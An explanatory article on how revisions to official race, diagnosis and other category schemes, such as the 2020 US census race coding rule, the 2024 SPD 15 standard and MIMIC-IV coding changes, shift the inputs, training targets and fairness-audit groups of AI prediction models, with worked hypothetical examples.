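# How changing official categories for race, disease and sex affect AI models and their evaluation

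## How official categories become model inputs, training targets and audit groups

Governments, hospitals and employers sort people into official categories such as race, diagnosis and sex because their work requires it. Hospitals bill insurers by diagnosis code, and US agencies use race data to monitor equal access to housing, education and employment. Statisticians call the resulting records administrative data. AI models are programs that learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. Their developers reuse administrative data heavily, along with census and official survey data, which contain the same categories.

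A category scheme is the official list of categories for a field, with their definitions, at a given date. A coding rule is the procedure that turns an answer or a clinical note into one of those categories. Agencies revise both. The US Census Bureau changed how it codes race answers in 2020, and US hospitals have moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code list for diagnoses and causes of death. A definition change, also known as label ontology drift, is any change in the scheme, the question or the coding rule that can alter a person's recorded category even though the person has not changed. After such a change, a model trained on the old codes may be run on the new ones, and a comparison between two groups may keep the old group names even though the groups contain different people.

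### One patient's record

Much medical AI research relies on data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) released the records of 364,627 of its emergency and intensive care patients, with names removed, in the *MIMIC-IV* database.

A woman from Brazil who comes to the emergency department might pick the Brazilian option from the hospital's list of races, which has both broad options, such as "Asian", and narrower ones, such as "Asian - Chinese". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) groups the narrow options into broad ones, following the hospital database's coding scheme and US census guidelines. This mapping classifies her as White. If she had picked "South American" instead, it would have classified her as Hispanic/Latino. She could not have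 been recorded as both, because the database has one race field and no separate field for ethnicity.

A patient's recorded category also depends on who collects it and which options the hospital offers. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* reports that registration clerks at a teaching hospital in central New York State ask patients and type the answers straight into the record, if they remember to and feel comfortable doing so, but some do not ask. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, review research in which clerks judged race from a patient's surname or appearance. They also describe a US National Institutes of Health project that pools records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several hospitals. All the hospitals used the two federal options for ethnicity, but some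 offered over 100 subcategories beneath them. Some gave patients of mixed race a "multiracial" option, while others had them tick every race that applied, so the same person could be coded differently at two of these hospitals.

Diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV come from hospital billing, so a researcher who wants to know what was wrong with the Brazilian patient gets the code that went on her bill. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left the data uncleaned so that the database would reflect real clinical records. Anyone who trains a model on it therefore also gets the oddities in what the clerk and the billing office entered.

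### Where the code enters an AI system

A stored code can serve as an input, a recorded fact that a model uses to make a prediction. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity this way, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), which examines the equations doctors use to judge lung function. Older versions of those equations used different reference values for different races, so a patient whose race code changed could get a different assessment from the same breathing test. Medicine has been moving to a race-averaged version. Removing the race field does not always remove the information, because some AI models can predict race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, even though humans seem unable to see any sign of it in the images.

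A code can also be the training target, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In the newest medical models, the same code is often both an input and a target. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, turned the records of 118 million patients into sequences of coded events (diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results) and trained a model to predict each event from the ones before it. Each diagnosis code is first a target and then an input to later predictions, so a change in the code list affects both what the model learns to predict and the data it predicts from.

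The scheme also limits which outcomes a model can predict. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe a model of this type from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. The model could forecast mortality only after they added a code for recorded death. It therefore forecasts recorded deaths, and while the hospitals consistently record deaths on their own premises, they can miss deaths at home.

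The third use is as a group field, the recorded attribute a fairness audit uses to divide people before comparing a model's decisions or errors across groups. Movva and colleagues used race this way to test several risk scores on 418,000 emergency visits. The scores predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed, will die or need intensive care, or will come back within 72 hours. They compared accuracy across four broad racial groups and again across 26 narrow ones. For several outcomes and measures, accuracy varied more among the five groups inside "Asian" than among the four broad groups. The scores were less accurate for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes.

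That last finding rests on the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be lower where an outcome is rarer, so part of the gap may reflect how often Brazilian patients have the outcome. AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, does not depend on how common the outcome is. On that score, no White subgroup differed significantly from the White group as a whole in predictions of admission or of critical illness. The differences in false alarms are harder to explain away. For every outcome, every broad group contained at least one subgroup whose false positive rate differed significantly from that of the whole group, and an auditor with only the four broad codes would have missed all of these subgroup differences.

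A category can also matter without being in the model's data if a written rule refers to it. Tsalidis and colleagues note that US law requires federally supported health programmes to collect and report race data under the health department's standards. Those standards build on the federal categories, so when the government revises the categories, the programmes' duty changes without any amendment to the law. A rule about how an AI system must treat people of a given race or sex can change in the same way.

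### Kinds of definition change

Definition changes come in several kinds, and the MIMIC databases alone supply examples of three.

- Rename: the code changes and the things it stands for do not. Between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, the identifiers of some laboratory tests changed by accident, and version 3.1 put them back.
- Split: one category becomes several. Version 3.0 expanded the insurance field to six categories, with private insurance and self-payment among them.
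- Merge: several categories become one. To compare three children's health systems, the researchers behind *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* collapsed ten ethnicity options at one of them into Hispanic and non-Hispanic.
- Moved boundary: the cut-off between neighbouring categories shifts. Epic's earlier model sorted the results of each laboratory test into ten equally full bands, and Nagarathnam and colleagues redrew them as thirty, with finer steps at the extremes.
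- New coding rule: the same answer leads to a different code, as happened to some race answers in the 2020 census.
- Removed field: the category disappears from the data. The documentation of MIMIC lists religion among the columns that MIMIC-IV dropped from its predecessor.

Some of these changes are easy to undo. A rename needs only a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. After a merge, anyone who still has the old records can recode them into the merged category to get a consistent series. A split is harder because the old records usually lack the narrower category. In the Boston data, 4,997 of the roughly 11,000 Asian patients gave no narrower group, so a crosswalk can't be used to identify which of them are Korean. Removing a field leaves auditors with no groups to compare, though a model that never used the field still runs as before.

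Moving category boundaries causes a less obvious problem when developers compare versions of a model. They track its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next event, and like to see it fall from one version to the next. Nagarathnam and colleagues point out that loss is not comparable across coding schemes. Predicting which of thirty bands a blood test result will fall into is a different task from predicting which of ten. They also redid their calculations of how large a model to train.

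### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term dataset shift for systematic differences between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, work with three basic types:

- Covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. A model built on adults and then tried on children meets this.
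- Prior shift, in full prior probability shift: the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes. A model built in specialist clinics meets it in general practice, where fewer patients have the disease.
- Concept shift: the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), changes, so that the same symptoms no longer carry the same risk.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows an older, stricter scheme in which covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed and prior shift requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed. Wan and colleagues drop such conditions because several shifts can occur at once in practice. Their looser definitions are more useful for definition changes, since a single rule change can produce all three kinds of shift.

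In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the code for a lung disease, and 20 of those 100 die within a year. Of the other 900, 18 die. If a stricter coding rule requires a confirming test, 40 of the 100 lose the code, and the 60 who keep it include 18 of the 20 who died.

If the code is an input to a model that predicts death, the drop in the share of patients who carry it, from 10% to 6%, is covariate shift. The rise in the death rate among them, from 20% to 30%, is concept shift, even though 38 people die under either rule. If the code is the training target, the same drop is prior shift, because the outcome has become rarer. Concept shift also occurs, because some patients with unchanged symptoms are less likely to receive the code. If an auditor uses the code only to divide patients into groups, the model's inputs and target don't change. Software that monitors the model for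 dataset shift would then raise no alarm, but the audit's results could change considerably.

The case is confusing because the data contain only codes, and the change is in how people are assigned those codes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, represent the patient's actual anatomy with a separate variable, Z, which nobody observes directly. The scan is an imperfect measurement of Z, and the diagnosis label is a separate piece of data. They use the term annotation shift for a change in class definitions that would give the same scan a different label. Their paper concerns images, but the same distinction applies to hospital records. When a definition changes, the coding of Z changes but Z itself does not. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and people may have to label some of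 the data again.

An analyst also cannot count on identifying the type of shift from the data. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* gives a practical example. It finds that MIMIC-IV patients look statistically different before and after the period when ICD-10 replaced ICD-9. Medicine and the patients were also changing in those years, and a before-and-after comparison does not separate these causes from the coding change.

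It helps to know what changed and when. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset publishers to describe changes in how they collected the data. Even a good description may not be enough in MIMIC-IV. Johnson and colleagues shifted every date to protect privacy and left only a three-year band for each patient, so an analyst cannot always tell whether a visit came before or after a coding change.

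### What recoding does to a group's average

When a definition change affects a group field, its effect on the audit is a matter of arithmetic. A new group's average is the average over the people now in it, weighted by the old groups they came from:

new error rate of group G = sum, over each old group H, of (share of G's present members who came from H) × (error rate of the members who came from H)

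In a hypothetical audit, a model errs on 10% of the 1,000 people in group A and 30% of the 100 people in group B. The agency then recodes 200 people from A to B. The model errs on 12% of those 200, or 24 people.

| | People before | Errors before | Rate before | People after | Errors after | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 800 | 76 | 9.5% |
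| Group B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 300 | 54 | 18% |
| Gap | | | 20 points | | | 8.5 points |

For group B, the formula gives one third of 30% plus two thirds of 12%, which is 18%. The gap has shrunk by more than half, although the model, the people and the 130 mistakes are the same. Both groups appear to improve because the model's error rate for the people who moved was higher than group A's average and lower than group B's. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

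Statistical agencies sometimes publish a misclassification matrix, a table giving, for each true or old category, the share of people recorded in each observed or new one. In this example it would show that 80% of A stayed, 20% went to B, and all of B stayed. Together with the group sizes, that is enough to calculate the weights, but not the model's 12% error rate on the people who moved. An analyst who assumed they had the same 10% error rate as the rest of A would put B's new rate at 16.7%. If the model had erred on 40% of them, the gap between the groups would have widened to about 34 points. The matrix alone therefore cannot show whether the gap widened or narrowed.

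The same arithmetic affects real statistics. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* compares rates of severe childbirth complications in Florida, calculated from different records of the mothers' race. Across the state, misclassification made little difference to most groups' rates, but it inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women. Within individual hospitals, it appeared to make rates look too low, especially for Hispanic women. A small error across a state is therefore poor evidence that the error is small in one hospital, and models are often trained or audited on data from a single hospital.

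### Error as disagreement with a chosen definition

Words like "misclassification" imply that the record differs from a correct category. For race, researchers usually treat the patient's own answer as correct. By that standard, some hospital records are quite inaccurate. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which electronic records matched the answers of 70.9% of the people who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic. Tsalidis and colleagues report that in one New York City health system, 66.5% of the patients who recorded their own race and ethnicity chose something different from what was in their record.

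People's own answers also change. Hudson and colleagues describe an analysis of surveys that asked the same adults about their race several years apart. About 4% of those who first answered White or Black later gave a different answer, compared with about 20% of those who first answered Hispanic and 52% of those who first reported more than one race. If a hospital had correctly recorded the first answers, its records for about half of that last group would no longer match their answers in the second survey.

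The measured error also depends on what counts as a match. The study of three children's health systems compared the answers of 4,333 parents with their children's medical records in three stages, using the same children and records each time but a different matching rule. The first stage produced the most mismatches. By the third, the record agreed with the parent for 79% to 88% of children, depending on the health system.

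Often, then, there is no true category, and an "error" is a disagreement with a definition that somebody chose. In its 2024 revision of the federal standard, the US government describes its race and ethnicity categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and disclaims any attempt to define race biologically or genetically. But the accidental changes to laboratory identifiers in MIMIC-IV were mistakes under any definition, and for some diagnoses a biopsy gives an answer that does not depend on billing. Even then, someone has to decide which biopsy findings count as the disease, and the ICD's editors can change which cases its code covers.

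## The 2020 US census change in how race answers were coded

The US census counted 2.9% of the population as multiracial (two or more races) in 2010 and 10.2% in 2020. Between the two counts, the Census Bureau changed both the race question and the rule for coding the answers. In 2020 it made the same changes to the American Community Survey (ACS), its large annual survey. AI researchers use individual ACS records to test whether models treat racial groups equally, so their race data from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

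### The new write-in lines and the new rule

Both censuses asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions. Under the 1997 version of Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15), the US standard for federal race and ethnicity data, Hispanic is an ethnicity, and Hispanic people can be of any race. The standard has five race categories: White, Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. Congress requires the census to offer a sixth answer, Some Other Race.

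In 2010, people who ticked White or Black had nothing more to fill in. The 2020 form added a write-in line and six example groups under each of those boxes, with instructions for people to print their origins as well as tick a box. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by an expert panel, the number of write-ins on the race question rose from almost 38 million in 2010 to almost 336 million in 2020.

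*Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) explains that the Census Bureau also changed how it coded answers. In 2010 the Bureau captured only the first 30 characters of an entry and gave it at most two codes. If an entry on the race question named more than two groups, coders put races ahead of Hispanic origins. In 2020 they captured 200 characters and coded up to six groups from left to right, using a single code list for races and Hispanic origins. In one of the Bureau's examples, a person writes Cuban, Thai and Filipino. The 2010 rule dropped "Cuban" and counted the person as Asian, while the 2020 rule kept all three and counted the person as Asian and Some Other Race. "Cuban" falls under Some Other Race because the standard does not treat Hispanic as a race and the Bureau puts Hispanic answers to the race question in that category.

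For one person, the 2020 procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. Keep the race for every box the person ticked. (Some Other Race was a partial exception: coders removed it where the written origin belonged to one of the five standard races.)
2. Look up the race that the code list gives for each written origin, whichever line the person wrote it on.
3. Add that race if the person did not tick it.
4. Count the person as multiracial if the result contains more than one race.

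The third step could classify someone who had ticked a single box as multiracial. Starr and Pao (2024) give several examples in *The Multiracial Complication*. A person who ticked only White and wrote "Argentina" was coded as White and Some Other Race. Someone who ticked only White and wrote "Cherokee" next to "English" and "German" was coded as White and American Indian. A white immigrant who wrote "South African" was coded as White and Black, because the code list treats South Africa as a Black place of origin, although most South Africans in the US are white.

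The rule also affected people who ticked Black. *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023), an analysis by the city's planning department, notes that a Black New Yorker who wrote "Guyanese" was coded as both Black and Some Other Race, because the code list gives Guyana no definite race. The Bureau also overrode some answers to the question on Hispanic origin. If a person ticked "not Hispanic" but wrote "Mexican" under race, the Bureau coded them as Hispanic.

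### How the counts changed

The National Academies set the two censuses beside the ACS for 2019, the last year of the old method, and 2020, the first year of the new one:

| Share of population | 2010 census | 2020 census | 2019 ACS | 2020 ACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White alone | 72.4% | 61.6% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Black alone | 12.6% | 12.4% | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| Asian alone | 4.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
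| Some Other Race alone | 6.2% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Two or more races | 2.9% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| Hispanic, of any race | 16.3% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 18.6% |

Hispanic people account for most of the change. The number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, while the number of Hispanics in the White-alone category fell from 26.7 million to 12.6 million, according to the Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021). The White and Some Other Race combination gained 17.6 million people, about 70% of the total multiracial increase.

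The ACS columns are only a year apart, so the population had little time to change. But the pandemic disrupted the 2020 survey. The Census Bureau released that year's results as experimental, and its *Improvements to the Race Question* (2021) advises against comparing them with ordinary ACS estimates. *Measuring Race in US Economic Statistics* (2022) warns that the rise from 11.3 million to 37.9 million multiracial people combines the effects of the new question, pandemic nonresponse and real demographic differences. Even so, the paper describes attributing most of the rise to the new format and coding as "tempting, and not entirely incorrect".

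### How much of the increase came from the method

Starr and Pao argue that the "multiracial boom" was largely a statistical illusion. Part of their evidence is how the increase varied by age. Between 2010 and 2020, the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, more than 450% among those aged 45 to 64, and less in younger groups. If more mixed-race births or a change in how people see themselves had caused the rise, it should have been greatest among the young, as it was between 2000 and 2010.

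These percentages exaggerate the contrast because so few older people were multiracial at the start. In percentage points, the Bureau's figures show a larger rise among children (from 5.6% to 15.1%) than among adults (from 2.1% to 8.8%). Still, it is hard to see why so many people over 65 would have begun identifying with a second race within ten years, and a new coding rule that applies at every age easily explains the increase.

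Their other evidence compares the ACS of 2019 with that of 2021, skipping the pandemic year, in three case studies:

- White Hispanics: the number in the White-alone category fell by about two thirds, while the number in White and Some Other Race grew about eightfold.
- People with Kenyan, South African or Zimbabwean ancestry: the White-alone group collapsed and the Black-and-White group soared, though the absolute numbers are small.
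- American Indians and Alaska Natives: people recorded as both White and Native came to outnumber those recorded as Native alone.

The Bureau has not released the full race answers, so nobody outside it can see who ticked one box and received a second race from the coders. As a stand-in, Starr and Pao use the ACS's separate ancestry question, for which the public records include up to two coded answers per person. This works less well for the White-and-Native group, because most of its growth came from people who did not list a Native ancestry. Some of them may have written a tribe third or fourth on the line under White, and others may have ticked both boxes, but the ancestry answers don't show which.

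Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The “Rise” of Multiracials?*, try to undo the change by recoding Hispanic respondents in the 2020 and 2021 American Community Survey by approximately the 2010 rule. A Hispanic person with exactly two races, one of them Some Other Race, no longer counted as multiracial unless the ancestry answers suggested a mixed background. They conclude that the new data processing doubled the multiracial share of the whole population and multiplied it by seven among Hispanics. After controls for birth decade, income, education and other characteristics, the odds of a Hispanic person being multiracial were almost 16 times as high in 2021 as in 2010 with the published codes, but slightly lower than in 2010 with the adjusted codes.

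The Current Population Survey, a separate government survey whose race question did not change in this period, showed no comparable jump in the number of people counted as multiracial. This is useful but not decisive evidence against a sudden change in how Americans see themselves, because the survey offers only the five standard races. A Hispanic person who had begun to think of herself as White and also something outside those five would have had no second box to tick.

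In *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues matched people's 2010 census records to their later answers in the American Community Survey. According to Ventura and Flores, the study found that 80% of the Hispanics later classed as multiracial had been classed as White alone in 2010.

Some of the growth in the multiracial population is real. Ventura and Flores find that even after the adjustment, people born in recent decades are more often multiracial than their elders. New York City's planners estimate that the new method could explain up to half of the recorded fall of 84,400 in the city's non-Hispanic Black population. They still attribute most of the city's multiracial growth to real change, because the number of people who were both Black and White doubled and the number who were both White and Asian nearly doubled.

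### The Census Bureau's defence

In 2021 the Bureau said it was confident that the differences were "largely due to" improvements in the question, processing and coding, along with some demographic change, and that its 2015 tests had led it to expect them. It disagrees with Starr and Pao mainly about whether the new numbers are better. The Bureau holds that the longer answers show how people really identify, and that the old rules discarded much of that information. Starr and Pao reply that origin and identity are different. A person may know of a Cherokee great-grandmother and still consider herself White, and the Bureau overrides her answer when it adds a race.

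Both positions depend on what people meant by the origins they wrote. The National Academies note that nobody has analysed whether people who ticked White and wrote in a tribe meant to report two races or only to give more detail. The panel concluded that it is unknown how much demographic change, changing identity and the new method each contributed to the increase, though the size of the jump in the ACS suggests that the method played a major role. It recommended that the Bureau work out how the 2010 procedures would have classified a sample of 2020 respondents, and publish a crosswalk. The Bureau has published a crosswalk between the two code lists, but no table of what the 2020 counts would have been under the old procedures.

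In January 2025 the Bureau told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, why it would not reprocess the 2020 data with the 2010 method. It said the comparison would be inaccurate because the 2020 form had more write-in areas and collected more answers. The objection has some merit, since the 2010 form had no write-in lines under White and Black and its rules did not cover them. But coders could ignore the answers on those lines and process the rest as before. The result would be inaccurate only to the extent that the new lines changed which boxes people ticked. Starr answered that the Bureau could release the data and let researchers judge for themselves.

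### The Modified Age and Race file

The Bureau does publish one alternative version of the 2020 race counts, to match the birth and death records it uses for its yearly population estimates. Those records generally have no Some Other Race category, so after each census the Bureau moves everyone in that category into the five standard races. The Bureau's *New Modified Age and Race Data From the 2020 Census* (2025) announced the latest version in March.

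*2020 Modified Age and Race Census (MARC) File* (Jensen, 2025), a presentation by a Census Bureau researcher, describes how the Bureau replaces Some Other Race in this file. If a person has Some Other Race and another race, the Bureau drops Some Other Race. If a person has only Some Other Race, it assigns the race of someone else in the household. Failing that, it used to assign the race of a neighbour in the same age group with the same answer on Hispanic origin. In 2024, shortly before the planned release, staff found implausible age distributions in many of the race groups and traced them to this editing process. They now look first for the person's answer in an earlier census, survey or other government record. Otherwise, a statistical model predicts a race from age, Hispanic origin and type of residence, as it did for some of the 27.9 million people in Some Other Race alone.

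The file reverses some effects of the 2020 coding rule but not others. It again counts the Argentine who ticked White as White alone, and the Guyanese New Yorker who ticked Black as Black alone. The people who wrote "Cherokee" and "South African" are still counted as multiracial, because the races the coders added for them are among the standard five. Someone who deliberately ticked both White and Some Other Race loses the second answer. Before the file existed, the National Academies published a rough version that reused the 2010 allocation shares. It put the multiracial population at 4.0% in 2020, compared with 2.9% in estimates carried forward from the 2010 census.

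The tables cover the nation, states and counties. They can provide consistent population totals for auditors who infer race from census tables. But they contain no individual records, so researchers cannot use them to correct the ACS data on which they test models.

### Fairness benchmarks built on ACS records

ACS records have been a standard fairness test since *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which defined five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance, to supplement an older dataset of incomes from 1994. In the income task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from facts such as age, occupation, education and hours worked. Race is one of the standard inputs for both the income and insurance tasks (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025).

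The race field in these records has one code for White alone, one for Black alone and one for everyone of two or more races. An Argentine recoded from White alone to two or more races therefore has the same code as someone with one Black and one Asian parent.

Studies that use only records from before 2020 avoid the problem. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audit income and employment models on California records from 2018, using race both as a model input and to define the groups they compare. Their categories are out of date but consistent. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) plots how many Californians in each racial group earned over $50,000 in each year from 2007 to 2019, the last year before the change. Anyone who extended that plot to 2021, or trained a model on 2019 records and tested it on 2021 records, would mix race data coded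 under two different rules. The Bureau also pools ACS records into five-year files, and the file for 2017 to 2021 contains three years under the old rule and two under the new one.

No published study appears to have measured how the recode affects fairness comparisons, so its effect has to be inferred from the counts. The multiracial group more than tripled in size, and the White-alone group shrank by about an eighth. The makeup of both groups also changed. In the census, Hispanics went from a third of multiracial people in 2010 to 60% in 2020, and from 12% of the White-alone group to 6%. The Asian-alone group hardly changed between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, so comparisons between years are safer for some groups than for others.

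A rough calculation shows what this could do to an audit. Suppose the whole rise in the ACS multiracial share, from 3.4% to 11.5% of the population, came from people whom the Bureau moved out of White alone. They would make up about 70% of the new multiracial group. Suppose also that a model errs on 10% of the old White-alone group and 14% of the old multiracial group, and that its decisions do not change. The table gives the result for two possible error rates among the people who moved:

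| Group | Old codes | New codes, if the model errs on 18% of those who moved | New codes, if it errs on 8% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White alone | 10% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Two or more races | 14% | 16.8% | 9.8% |
| Gap | 4 points | 7.8 points | −0.5 points |

The error rates are hypothetical, and some of the real rise has other causes. But the recode alone could make the model look either much less fair in 2021 than in 2019 or nearly free of bias. An auditor could get some idea of which is more likely by measuring the model's errors on White Hispanics in the 2019 records, since most of the people whose category changed came from that group.

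If race is also an input, the model's decisions may change too. A model trained on 2019 records has learned how the multiracial code related to the outcome among people who had that code then. In the 2021 records, millions of people who would previously have been coded as White alone have the multiracial code, and the model may score them differently even though their jobs, schooling and hours are the same. Removing race from the inputs would prevent this, but the audit groups would still change.

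Having more than three times as many people in the multiracial group also makes estimates of its error rate more precise, so a gap that was not statistically significant in 2019 could be significant in 2021 at the same size. An auditor who left out the multiracial group because it was small and mixed, as Starr and Pao say many social scientists did, would have excluded about 3% of the population in 2019 and more than 11% a year later.

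One common way of grouping people avoids much of this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* combines the Hispanic and race questions into one field, in which every Hispanic person is "Hispanic" and everyone else keeps their race code. An Argentine who answers yes to the Hispanic question is therefore in the same group in 2010 and 2020. The new rule still affects non-Hispanic people, including those who wrote "Cherokee" or "South African". The census count of multiracial non-Hispanics rose from 6.0 million in 2010 to 13.5 million in 2020, and nobody knows how many of the additional 7.5 million ticked only one box.

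## US race standards since 2024 and the datasets that use older categories

The Census Bureau coded answers about race in the 2020 census under the 1997 version of SPD 15, the federal standard for data on race and ethnicity. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (2024), the White House office that sets statistical rules for US agencies, replaced that version with a new one. The new version is still in force, but the Census Bureau has dropped its plan to use it in the American Community Survey (ACS) and has proposed to stop asking about race in the census. Most AI datasets use the 1997 categories or lists that a sheriff's office or a group of researchers drew up.

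### What the 2024 revision changed

The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the standard through three versions, which differ mainly as follows:

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | An ethnicity, separate from race | An ethnicity, separate from race | One of seven equal categories |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | One category | Two categories | Two categories |
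| Middle Eastern or North African | Part of White | Part of White | A category of its own |
| People of mixed background | The one category that best fits how their community sees them | One or more races | One or more of the seven categories |
| Detail below the main categories | Optional | Optional | Required, unless an agency gets an exemption |

Under the 1997 format, someone who identified only as Mexican could answer yes to the Hispanic question but had no fitting answer to the race question. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic people, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as Some Other Race alone. On the new form, the same person can tick only "Hispanic or Latino", and agencies must accept that as a complete answer.

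Agencies must also treat the seven categories equally when they publish tables. Many fairness studies, however, put every Hispanic person in one group and sort everyone else by race, so much of the 2020 recode didn't affect them. A federal table built that way would apply a special rule to Hispanic people, which the standard appears to forbid unless a programme has approval to focus on one group. Federal tables will instead count someone who ticks both Hispanic and Black in a multiracial and multiethnic group, or in both the Hispanic and the Black totals. Researchers with individual records can still group people the old way, but those who rely on published tables may not be able to.

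The new Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category covers people previously classified as White. About 3.5 million people, around 1% of the population, reported such origins in the 2020 census, so moving them to a separate category should barely change a model's average error rate for White people. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 people recorded as White are MENA, and that a model errs on 25% of them and on 10% of the other 985. An auditor would see a 10.2% error rate for White people under the old categories, but 10% for White people and 25% for MENA people under the new ones.

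The Office of Management and Budget chose a common list of detailed answers, rather than letting each agency pick its own, so that datasets would stay comparable. The list consists of the largest groups within each category in 2020, which gives bigger samples but favours established groups. Advancing Justice – AAJC (2026), an Asian American civil rights organisation, points out that the six largest Asian groups made up 80% of the Asian American population but only 55% of its growth between 2020 and 2024. The Nepalese population grew by 40% in that time. Nepalese Americans have no checkbox on the default list and have to write their answer in, so their code depends on the agency's rule for write-ins.

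### How the form alone moves the counts

Much of the evidence for the new design comes from the Census Bureau's 2015 National Content Test. The Bureau sent different versions of the race question to a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million homes, then reinterviewed about 75,000 respondents to learn how they understood the question and how they preferred to identify. Unlike the 2020 census, the test gave each version to comparable households, so differences between the results come from the form.

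On the combined question, about 70% of Hispanic respondents ticked only Hispanic, and far fewer chose Some Other Race than on the two-question form. An auditor who looks only at the race field would find many Hispanic people under White or Some Other Race in data from the two-question form, but most of them under Hispanic alone in data from the combined question.

Some members of the public feared that Afro-Latinos would tick only Hispanic and be left out of the Black totals. The test found no significant difference in the Afro-Latino count between the two formats, and the count was slightly higher when the combined question also had detailed checkboxes and write-in fields. In smaller, in-depth interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only Hispanic on the combined question, although all of them had ticked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. The interviews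 are weak evidence about national totals, but they compare the same people's answers on different forms. The test compares totals for different people, so gains elsewhere could mask some losses. The Office of Management and Budget accepted the combined question and made Afro-Latino responses a priority for further research.

Geography doesn't determine who belongs in the MENA category either. Several commenters wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but most test respondents who identified with those groups did not tick MENA when the form offered it.

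A single sentence of instructions can change how people answer. The working group behind the revision wanted the form to add, "Note, you may report more than one group." The note was meant to encourage multiple answers, but later testing found that it produced a sizeable drop in them. The final standard leaves it out. To an analyst, such a drop would look like a fall in the multiracial population.

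These results make it difficult to convert records between the two standards. A Hispanic woman recorded as White under the 1997 standard might tick only Hispanic on the new form, or both Hispanic and White. A person who ticked only Hispanic on the new form has no race to record under the 1997 standard. For such a person, a model trained on the older categories that uses race as an input will receive either a blank or a code that wasn't in its training data. National proportions from the test can help adjust a group's total, but they can't determine how to recode a particular person.

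### Later deadlines, and the old standard in the ACS

The 2024 standard applied at once to new federal data collections and gave existing ones five years to comply. Agencies first had to submit action plans. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget moved both deadlines, and in March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget moved the one for action plans again:

| Announcement | Action plans due | Existing collections comply by |
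| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 28 September 2025 | 28 March 2029 |
| September 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 28 September 2029 |
| March 2026 | 28 March 2027 | 28 September 2029 |

The Congressional Research Service still gave the March 2029 compliance date in its April 2026 update, which misses the first extension.

The ACS was to adopt the new question in 2027, making it an early and important user. The Census Bureau had already asked for comments on a new code list for the detailed answers in both the ACS and the 2030 census. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed the plan as late as April 2026. The Bureau then said, in a supplement to a Federal Register listing dated 11 May, that the survey would use the 1997 standard.

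Neither the Bureau nor the Office of Management and Budget answered the outlet's questions about the change. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped create the new standard, sees no possible reason except politics, given how long the Bureau had tested the question and how ready it was. Circumstantial evidence supports this view. Two weeks later, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the budget office's current director, Russell Vought, published an attack on the standard, arguing that finer racial classification produces more grievances and more race-based policies. But nobody has shown that this argument led to the decision.

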